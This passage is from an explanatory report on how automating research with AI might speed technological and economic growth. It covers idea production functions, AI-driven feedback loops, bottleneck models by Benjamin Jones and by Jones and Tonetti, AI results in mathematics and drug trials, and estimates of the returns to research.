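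The change would be gradual. If the growth of research effort rose from 4% to 40% overnight, the equation gives technological growth of about 6% after five years and 11% after ten. If research effort stopped growing, progress would slow towards zero, because a constant number of researchers would face harder and harder problems. In this theory, lasting growth comes from a growing research workforce, which depends on a growing population. Jones therefore expects growth in rich countries to slow unless something else enlarges the research workforce, and names AI as one candidate.

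### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at ¾ and β at 2.4, using estimates for the American economy from 1930 to 2015. If research effort grows at 4% a year, roughly its historical rate, technology grows by 1.25% a year. A century at that rate would multiply the level of technology by about 3.5. They use "a century in a decade" to mean making the same gain in ten years.

Progress would have to be ten times as fast, which would require research effort to jump immediately by a factor of 10^(1/λ), or about 21.5. Effort would then have to grow by 40% a year to maintain that speed as ideas got harder to find, reaching about 620 times its original level by the end of the decade.

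Human research effort could not grow that much in ten years, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI research effort could. When they wrote, the computing needed to run a model of a given ability was falling roughly tenfold a year, while the computing available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would multiply the number of copies that could be run by 25 each year. In their conservative scenario, AI companies can no longer make their training runs bigger and other improvements slow down, so AI research effort grows only fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years. They calculate that technology would end the decade at about 50 times its starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving the equation exactly with their values gives a factor nearer 33, or about 280 years, which doesn't affect the argument.

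The estimate depends on several assumptions. The decade starts only when AI systems together can do as much research as all human researchers, and the experiments of 2026 suggest that this had not happened in machine learning, let alone in biology. The estimate also assumes that ten times as many copies provide ten times as much research effort, and it treats research as pure thought, ignoring delays such as waiting for a cell culture to grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment would slow things down, but still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

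The calculations also assume that λ and β stay the same. Economists estimated them from a period in which research effort grew about 20-fold, but the conservative scenario multiplies effort by ten million. An equation that fits the first increase could be badly wrong about the second. A century of progress in a decade would require multiplying effort by 620, which is also outside the historical range, but by much less, so that claim is the more credible of the two.

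### Copies, speed and training

A surgeon's skill is rival, since she can operate on only one patient at a time. A trained AI model's skill is stored in a file that any number of computers can run at once, so only the computers are rival. A university that wants a thousand more chemists has to teach each of them for years, while an AI company that has trained one good artificial chemist needs only the hardware to run another 999.

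Making AI researchers think faster can speed up progress more than adding copies of them. With λ at ¾, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 32 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. A researcher who thinks a hundred times faster avoids this problem, and could make progress a hundred times as fast if everything else in the laboratory kept up. Companies can use extra computing to run more copies or to let each copy reason for longer.

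Training could improve the whole AI workforce at once, because developers can start from the last model and give every copy the same improvements. Education also makes human researchers more productive, but Jones points out that it raises research effort only once. Twenty years of schooling makes each researcher better than an untrained person by a fixed amount, and the next generation has to start again. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine an AI system that spends the equivalent of a million years learning a branch of mathematics that is only five years old.

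Their figure of 25-fold growth leaves out gains in quality, so they think it is an underestimate. They give the example of Garry Kasparov, the strongest chess player of the time, who in 1999 beat tens of thousands of people voting on each move with advice from four world-class players. The example shows how much one better researcher could contribute, but it also counts against the assumption that enough copies of a mediocre researcher would be enough.

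### AI that improves AI

Automated researchers could also work on AI itself. If they made AI software more efficient, the same computers could run more of them, and the larger workforce could improve the software again.

Nearly every useful technology helps further research a little. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper copier, which saved Xerox's own engineers some trips to the library. This did not lead to explosive progress in photocopiers, because the gain was tiny and did not build on itself. An AI feedback loop could fade in the same way if each generation of systems found smaller improvements than the last.

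Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how the idea production function can describe the loop. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that AI does with one unit of computing. If AI does all the work on a fixed stock of computers *C*, research effort is *S* = *C* · *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

*g*_A = *α* · *C*^λ · *A*^(λ−β)

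Progress accelerates as the software improves if λ/β is above 1, which means that each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency. If the ratio is below 1, progress slows down. The ratio is only about one third for the American economy as a whole, but it varies a lot between technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled every two years for decades, and Jones estimates a β of only about 0.2 for that field.

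In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. In image recognition, for example, the computing needed for a given result fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, so the ratio of the two growth rates was probably above 1.

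Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the assumption that enough weak researchers can equal a strong one. He argues that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. In his model, AI must therefore both do more work per unit of computing and learn to do research tasks that only people could do before. Each kind of improvement has its own ratio, and both ratios must be above 1.

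Tadepalli's estimate for new abilities is 3.45, which is comfortably high. His estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, the loop sustained itself in 49% of simulations. That percentage depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The loop never sustained itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

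The simulations leave out the computing that AI researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing. One analysis suggested that more thinking can easily make up for fewer experiments. The other assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, and it suggested that more thinking cannot make up for fewer experiments at all, in which case the loop would almost certainly stall. With only 27 observations, Whitfill and Wu could not tell which analysis was right.

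Progress also depends on how long each pass through the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In the simplest equations, accelerating growth reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new system takes at least a month to train, for example, progress can still be faster than exponential but never infinitely fast. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten training runs, as they have in the past, though presumably not without limit.

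A feedback loop in which AI improves AI would mainly affect how soon automated researchers became numerous and how good they became. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario does not include this loop, so its projection of a century of progress in a decade does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

### Diminishing returns

The number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips is now more than 18 times what it was in the early 1970s. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern across industries, products and companies. Research effort rose steeply while each researcher achieved less. On this evidence, adding researchers is a poor way to speed up progress, since the world has added many and progress has not sped up.

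The idea production function already allows for this, because economists chose β to fit the same history. This value of β implies that even a large workforce has to keep growing to sustain rapid progress. If research effort rose a thousandfold overnight and then stayed constant, with λ at ¾ and β at 2.4, the first year would bring about 60 years of ordinary progress and the tenth year only three or four. The first-year figure is unrealistic because factories and clinical trials could not keep up, but the decline would be real. The case for a long acceleration therefore depends on AI research effort growing year after year, which requires more chips, more electricity or better software.

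The other reason for diminishing returns is duplication, represented by λ. It might be less of a problem for AI than for human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is a fall in average ability, because the most talented people go into research first. Copies of an AI model would avoid that fall because they are all equally able. But copies with the same training may all try the same approach.

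Duplication could also get worse as the workforce grows. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation in which progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because researchers eventually run out of things to do in parallel and have to wait for one another's results. Assuming ideas do not get harder to find, a ten-millionfold increase in effort raises technological growth from 1.5% to about 20% a year. That is just over the tenfold speed-up they were looking for, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear" if ideas do get harder to find. The choice of equation therefore matters more to their conclusion than the exact growth rate of AI.

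### Papers and progress

Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900. In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress over the same period was constant or even slowed. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades, the scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones. In 1970, about 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel prize had been published in the previous 20 years, compared with about 50% by 2015. Each measure has faults. A lower share of recent discoveries could mean that committees now take longer to recognise good work, and a popular index of "disruptive" papers does not count AlphaFold as one. But all the measures indicate that progress has not kept pace with the number of papers.

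Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that science has slowed mainly because of a shortage of easy discoveries. Physicists in the 1890s wrongly thought their field was nearly complete, and new tools keep opening up new fields, such as genetics and computer science. They suspect that the sheer number of papers is slowing science down. Scientists can read only so much, so they concentrate on work that is already famous and overlook unusual papers. Universities reward researchers for publishing often, which makes risky projects unattractive. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, using AI to write more papers would not speed up progress, because a lack of papers is not what limits it.

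Some evidence links AI use to narrower research. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, of which 0.75% used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as other scientists and received nearly five times as many citations. To measure breadth, they used a language model to place papers on a map of topics and compared samples of papers with and without AI. The AI papers covered a range of topics about 4.6% smaller, and engagement between scientists was 22% lower. AI papers clustered in areas where data were plentiful.

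A difference of 4.6% is small, and it does not show that AI caused the narrowing. Scientists who already worked on popular, data-rich problems may have had more use for AI. Most of the evidence also concerns older kinds of machine learning, which need large datasets. A system that reasons from theory or runs its own experiments would not necessarily draw research toward data-rich problems, although Hao and colleagues' early results for language models look similar.

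Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument is harder to answer. It applies less to estimates of β, which are based on productivity, crop yields and chip density instead of counts of papers. But forecasters still have to decide how much research effort an AI system is equivalent to. If AI lets a chemist write three times as many papers without making more discoveries, *S* has not tripled, and a forecast that assumes it has will overestimate progress. In their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), written for two American senators, Kapoor and Narayanan recommended paying for better measures of progress before paying scientists to adopt more AI.

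Their argument is strongest while people still do the reading. A fully automated research community might read every paper it produced, so reading would no longer be a bottleneck. It would still have to recognise the few papers worth building on, and in the shadow evaluations the agents were poor judges even of their own work. Outside mathematics, a thousandfold increase in output would also include many false results that somebody would have to find.

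## What would still hold progress back

Even if automated researchers could identify the few papers worth building on, some experiments would still have to wait for cells to divide. A *bottleneck* is a research task that stays slow or scarce and so limits overall progress, however fast the other tasks become. Economists disagree about how much bottlenecks would slow AI-driven research, and much of the disagreement is about how quickly machines could take over the slow tasks.

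### Five limits on intelligence

A larger or smarter research workforce helps only until something else runs short. Amodei illustrates what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence with an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring another pilot. He lists five things that might run short in research.

Experiments would still take time. Bacteria take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that a superintelligence with the same results would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another, are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and institutions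 also slow progress. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. Finally, physics sets a minimum energy for each bit that a computer erases.

Only the laws of physics are permanent limits. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the others over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. A writer in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable.

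Amodei thinks a shortage of insight holds biology back more than slow experiments do. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The gene-editing tool CRISPR, for example, comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. The same few people also tend to make several such discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Amodei concludes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often.

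This argument relies on hindsight. CRISPR looks overdue now that it works, but nobody has counted the ideas that looked just as promising and failed after years in the laboratory. Amodei's list also does not show how much each limit would slow progress, which economists use a model to estimate.

### Benjamin Jones's model

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, compares research to walking down an endless hallway of closed doors, most of which lead to broom closets. In a talk on *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he said GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, had suggested about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew, in effect labelling many of the doors. But a suggested material is usually the start of a research project, because somebody still has to make it, test it and turn it into a product.

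The model in Benjamin Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks and replaces the single quantity of research effort in the idea production function with

*R* = (average of *r*_j^θ)^(1/θ)

where *r*_j is the amount of task *j* that gets done. The answer to "how much would AI speed this field up?" then depends on three quantities:

- *γ* is the share of research tasks that machines perform. Microscopes and centrifuges count as machines, as well as computers.
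- *M* is how productive the machines are at those tasks.
- *θ* sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ is 1, *R* is an ordinary average, and a huge gain on one task can make up for no gain on another. The lower θ is, the more the worst task matters.

At θ = −1, *R* is a harmonic mean. If two equally important tasks both start with a productivity of 1 and one becomes a million times more productive, the ordinary average rises to about 500,000, but the harmonic mean rises only to just under 2.

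In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it in the way that produces the fastest progress. Now let machines become *m* times as productive, and let them take over some human tasks so that people keep only a fraction *ρ* of the ones they have today. If machines start with a share *s* of research spending, progress speeds up by a factor of

[ *m*^(−b) · *s* · (1 − *ρ*(1 − *γ*)) / *γ* + *ρ*(1 − *s*) ]^(−1/b), where *b* = θ/(θ − 1).

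In official figures for the United States and other rich countries, wages are about two thirds of research spending, so Jones sets *s* at one third. With θ = −1, *b* is ½.

If machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, and people still do all of theirs, the second half of the formula is ⅔ and progress speeds up by (⅔)^(−2), or 2.25 times. The speedup comes from two equal gains. With θ = −1, tasks behave like steps done one after another, and the human steps take two thirds of both the time and the money. Once the machine steps take no time, the project moves 1.5 times as fast. They also cost nothing, so the laboratory can spend the savings on 50% more researchers, which makes the project another 1.5 times as fast.

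The other cases work the same way. Human tasks now take 67% of the budget. If infinitely productive machines also take on 25% of those tasks, the rest account for half of today's budget, and progress speeds up at most 2 × 2 = 4 times. If they take on 90%, the rest account for a fifteenth, and the limit is 15 × 15 = 225 times. A tenfold speed-up requires the remaining tasks to account for no more than 1/√10, or about 32%, of today's budget, so machines would have to take on about 53% of the human tasks.

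Real machines will not be infinitely productive, so the table applies Jones's formula to less extreme cases. It keeps his assumption that machines perform half of all research tasks at the start.

| Human tasks that machines take over | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 100 times as productive | Unlimited productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
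| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

AI speeds up research more by taking over more tasks than by getting better at the ones it already does. Machines that are ten times as productive and do 90% of today's human work speed up research more than infinitely productive machines that do half of it. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would therefore speed up research less than tenfold in any field where people still had to do more than half of their current work.

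AI is also only one kind of research machine. If it did half of the research tasks that machines do and became infinitely good at them, while microscopes and particle accelerators stayed the same, progress would be only 1.44 times as fast. That would still raise American productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, and Jones calculates that after 150 years living standards would be about 50 times as high as today's.

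These factors describe the initial jump. Where ideas get harder to find as a field advances, the speed-up shrinks later. There may also be bottlenecks across technologies, because an economy depends on many of them at once. If progress became a hundred times as fast in half of them and stayed the same in the rest, the overall speed-up, calculated as a harmonic mean, would be just under twofold.

### Where θ = −1 comes from

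The estimate comes from a 2019 study of teamwork by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They examined how the impact of a team's papers and patents depends on its members' individual records in hundreds of fields. They found that θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1, so a team's impact depended more on its weaker members than on its stronger ones.

The study varied the people in a team, so applying its result to AI assumes that a slow research task holds back a project in the same way as a weak colleague holds back a paper. Jones offers other reasons to think θ is low. Amdahl's Law, a rule for the speed of computer systems, combines the speeds of the parts as a harmonic mean, which corresponds to θ = −1. Computers have also cut the time for some research tasks to almost nothing. A large matrix calculation that would take Jones a lifetime by hand takes his computer a minute,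 but progress in understanding the economy has not sped up nearly as much.

The share of human tasks that machines must take over depends heavily on θ. Even with infinitely productive machines, a tenfold speed-up requires them to take over 30% of these tasks if θ is −½ and 73% if θ is −3. No experiment has yet measured θ by giving research teams better or worse AI, although Jones explains how AI benchmarks could be used for this.

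### Weak links across the economy

Today's desktop computers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the people who use them are not 100 million times more productive. Charles Jones, the Stanford growth economist whose estimates of β appeared earlier, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that this is because people still have to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test. He calls such tasks weak links.

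*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, models weak links in the whole economy. It describes the strength of bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Benjamin Jones's parameter θ equals (σ − 1)/σ, so his θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, or a θ of about −2.3, which means stronger bottlenecks. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a later version uses a σ of 0.2, or a θ of −4.

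The share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously over the same period. This is evidence for a low σ, because when one task becomes very cheap but cannot easily replace others, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on it.

If σ is low, automating only part of the economy raises output little. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of income, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). Software is about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would add at most about 2% to output for any σ up to 0.5. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an example from Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs,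 and output rises by only 19%. The formula gives that result with σ at 0.2.

The calculation assumes that nothing else changes, so everyone whose work the machines have taken over stays idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and worked as productively as the people already there, the exponent would become 1/(1 − σ) and output would rise about 2.4-fold. An accountant needs time to become an electrician, so the true gain would start near the lower figure and rise as people retrained.

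#### From history to forecast

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first measured how fast machines had taken over tasks in the past. They had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate what share of them was automated at various dates. For American private business, the share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took on 1.7% of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on output and wages, and calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, productivity growth since then would have been at least 87% lower.

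These results depend heavily on a language model's guesses about the past. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation were half as high as estimated, their figure of 3.6 points would fall to 0.1.

The forecasting model adds a feedback loop in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. Jones and Tonetti run it with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Machines in that industry improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people and took over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year.

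The most recent results, from slides for a talk Charles Jones gave in May 2026, are slightly higher than those in the March version of the paper. If AI continues past patterns, growth rises from 2% a year to only about 2.6% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is about 15% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. If every machine improves like a computer, growth starts at 4.7% and reaches 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040, when income is 3.2 times as high as it would be with 2% growth.

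Growth after that depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. In the March version of the fast case, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow case, which assumption is used makes almost no difference for 75 years.

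### The speed of automation

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reach a very different forecast. They divide research into sectors that help one another. Better software, for example, speeds up work on chips. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says more simply that explosive growth requires each dollar spent on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output.

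In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. Real growth could not become infinite because each round of improvement takes time, as Ord's work on generation times shows. But growth in the model does keep accelerating, and bottlenecks do not prevent this if machines take over tasks fast enough.

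That condition divides the two forecasts, as Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) also observe in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. Both forecasts allow for bottlenecks, but Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on the past, while Davidson and colleagues base it on recent AI progress.

Jones and Tonetti's equations show how much the speed of automation affects growth. Let *x* be the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As long as machines receive a constant share of income, automation adds about *x*/(1 − σ) to yearly growth. With σ at 0.3, an *x* of 1.7% adds 2.4 percentage points, an *x* of 4.2% adds 6, and an *x* of 30% adds 43. Even with the strongest possible bottlenecks, where σ is zero, an *x* of 30% would add 30 points. So disagreements about σ change the forecast much less than disagreements about *x*. The calculation assumes that machines keep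 improving fast enough to be worth using for all the new tasks, and that someone builds them.

There are good reasons not to take *x* from history. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, which improves every machine at once. Companies in the model cannot direct research at the tasks that hold them back, although they would have strong financial reasons to do so. The model also leaves out AI research that mainly improves AI, which Davidson and colleagues include by making software a separate sector.

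Bayesian Investor objects that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems that learn many kinds of work at once. He expects robots to do general physical labour as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks energy and other physical resources would be the main limits after that. His evidence for fast progress comes mostly from cognitive work, where METR has found that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, so he is extrapolating when he predicts similar progress in work such as rewiring an old building or caring for a confused patient.

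Charles Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car. Driverless cars completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the world's driving. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. However, Davidson and colleagues' six years would begin only once software research was fully automated. That had not happened by late 2026, when AI agents were still failing at open-ended machine learning projects.

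Faster automation might also change what companies choose to invent. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI helps companies combine ideas from distant fields, but it helps their competitors too, so each invention earns money for a shorter time. Beyond a certain level of automation, companies in the model can switch to smaller, safer improvements. Overall progress may still speed up, because those improvements come more often, but it can also slow down.

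### Mathematics

Pure mathematics has almost none of the bottlenecks Amodei describes. A proof needs no cell cultures or volunteers, and software can often check it. Benjamin Jones names pure mathematics as a field where superintelligence could multiply progress enormously, and the results of 2026 are an early test of that claim.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong in December 2026, the user djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were solved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for one year was four.

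AI did not achieve this just by searching for counterexamples, which are often easier to find by brute force than general proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

With θ at −1 and unlimited machine productivity, Benjamin Jones's formula gives a 60-fold speed-up only if machines have taken over more than four fifths of the human work. A share that large is plausible for settling a well-known problem, where finding the proof is most of the job. Mathematicians also invent concepts and decide which questions deserve attention, and a count of solved problems does not measure the speed of that work.

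The pace may not last, because the list contains problems that had built up over decades. A new method may quickly solve the ones within its reach and then slow down. The figures also measure results per year, while Jones's model measures progress per dollar. AI companies may have spent far more on these problems than universities did, which would make the speed-up per dollar smaller than the speed-up per year.

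Even so, the results are evidence against applying the historical rate of automation to every field. At 1.7% a year, machines would need about 40 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do. In mathematics, they needed only months to take over much of the work of solving known problems. This supports Davidson and colleagues' assumption about the speed of automation for research that is done entirely on a computer and has a reliable way to check the answer. Software research meets the first condition and partly meets the second, though it also needs computing time for experiments.

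### Drug development

A new medicine has to pass a series of tests that thinking alone can't complete. Researchers first try the compound on cells and animals. In phase 1, a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, take it so that doctors can look for side effects and find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to help, usually in dozens or a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group, often thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

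DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, estimated how long the stages of drug development take on average and how many drugs pass them.

| Stage | Average time until the next stage | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on cells and animals, after chemists first make the compound | 31 months | Not estimated here |
| Phase 1 | 20 months | 60% |
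| Phase 2 | 30 months | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 31 months | 62% |
| Review by the regulator | 16 months | 90% |

Taking a drug from cell and animal tests to approval takes about 128 months, or nearly 11 years, not counting the time needed to find a biological target and design a compound. Even if AI cut the time for cell and animal tests to zero, a drug would still need about eight years from its first human trial to approval.

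But a long delay does not limit how many drugs arrive each year, because companies can run many trials at once. AI could increase the number of drugs approved each year by choosing better candidates. Multiplying the figures in the last column gives an overall success rate of about 12%, so about seven of every eight drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI could predict every failure in advance, the same number of trials would produce more than eight times as many approved drugs, though the first of them would still take years to arrive because the trials would be no shorter.

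Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, shows how unevenly AI has sped up drug development so far. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico used AI both to pick the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. The company went from choosing the target to naming a candidate drug in about 18 months. The first person took the drug in late 2021, but phase 2a results did not come until 2025.

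Xu, Ren and colleagues published those results in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib for 12 weeks, and measured how much air they could force out of their lungs. The 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained 98 millilitres on average, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging but uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the two groups overlap, the trial's main purpose was to test safety, and some patients stopped taking the drug because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether rentosertib slows the disease.

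Other drugs that computers helped to find have had mixed results. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger designed largely with physics simulations, went further than rentosertib. Its owner, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the pill had beaten placebo in two phase 3 trials, which had taken about two years. In May 2025, Recursion, which uses AI to analyse images of cells, dropped REC-994, its drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

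*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded, which is about average. If these rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, the gain in phase 1 would lead to about one and a half times as many approved drugs. Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI helps in phase 2, where most drugs fail and better predictions would help most. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but it is less clear whether it can identify which biological targets matter in a disease.

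Predicting how a new drug will act in patients is difficult partly because data are missing. Bazzichi and colleagues cite research that found AI sped up drug discovery most for moderately novel drugs, and in companies with enough expertise to rule out false leads. For a truly new target, there are few past trials to learn from. More reasoning cannot fully replace results from testing the drug in patients, which is why Amodei counts data and the speed of the physical world as separate limits.

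Not all of the eight years of human testing are biologically necessary. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech took their covid vaccine from the first human injection to emergency authorisation in less than eight months. They overlapped the trial phases, and regulators reviewed the data as they arrived. The virus was also spreading so fast that a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers soon gave a clear result. AI could help shorten other trials by finding suitable patients sooner, or by identifying early signs in the blood that predict whether a treatment will work. Researchers would first have to show that these signs are reliable by following patients until the outcome is known.

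Trials for slow diseases will still involve some waiting. A treatment meant to prevent dementia over ten years needs a long trial unless somebody finds an early sign that it works. Patients are also scarce. If AI produced ten times as many promising drugs for pulmonary fibrosis, their trials would compete for the same patients and lung specialists, and companies would have to decide which drugs to test first.

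## How far faster innovation would improve welfare

The argument for automating research includes two claims about welfare: that innovation was the main cause of past changes in welfare, and that more and faster innovation would do more good than harm. For humans, the evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. The second is less certain, partly because research that helps cure diseases could also help someone create them.

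### The historical record

In 1900, 18% of American boys died before their first birthday. By 2005, the share of American males who had died did not reach 18% until age 62. This comparison and the American figures in the table come from *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022). The world figures come from *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), which the economist Matt Clancy wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

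| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, United States | 47.3 years (1900) | 78.5 years (2018) |
| Deaths in infancy per 1,000 births, United States | 100 (1915) | 5.6 (2017) |
| Life expectancy, world | 56.1 years (1970) | 72.8 years (2019) |
| Yearly income per person, world, in 2017 dollars | 5,760 (1970) | 16,552 (2019) |

Research explains only part of these gains. Richer families eat better, and richer governments build sewers and train doctors. Clancy cites work by Jamison and colleagues that attributes 68% to 80% of the fall in deaths among children under five to "technical progress", but they use that term for everything not explained by income, women's education and the number of doctors. Clancy assumes that half of the rise in life expectancy comes directly from science. He adds an eighth of the other half because science also raises incomes, which brings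 the total to about 56%.

The true share could be well above or below that. The effects of public works and research are also hard to separate, since cities had a much stronger reason to clean their water once Pasteur and others had shown that germs cause disease. Research was probably necessary for most of the gain in health, but cities still had to build the water systems.

Clancy credits technology with about half of the 2% yearly growth in US income. Most of the rest came from changes that cannot continue indefinitely, such as longer schooling. He estimates that a one-year pause in science would eventually leave income 0.25% lower in every later year, which is a quarter of the growth that technology adds in one year. Companies would limit the loss by continuing to develop products from what scientists already knew.

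### What a dollar of research returns

Benjamin Jones, whose model of bottlenecks appeared earlier, and former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers estimated the value of research from the growth of the whole economy. Their method accounts for failed research as well as successes, because national research spending includes both. Older studies often examined single inventions and rarely covered failures. One found that research on hybrid corn, a success, returned about $7 for every dollar spent.

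Imagine that a country stops all research for a year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves a year's research spending, but every later discovery arrives a year late, so the country is always one year's growth poorer than it would have been. The benefit per dollar of research is

benefit per dollar = *g* / (*r* · *k*)

- *g* is the yearly growth of income per person, 1.8% in the United States.
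- *k* is the share of national income that goes to research, 2.7%.
- *r* is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which a benefit counts for less the later it arrives. Jones and Summers use 5%.

At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent gain of 1.8% is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 0.36 of a year's income. The research costs 0.027 of a year's income, so each dollar spent on it returns about $13 (0.36 / 0.027 ≈ 13.3). A discount rate of 1% would raise this return to about $67, and one of 10% would lower it to about $6.70.

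The calculation assumes that research causes all growth in income per person, that it does so immediately, that using the results requires no other spending, and that income captures all the benefits. Jones and Summers relax these assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the calculation | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Research takes 10 years to pay off | $8.10 |
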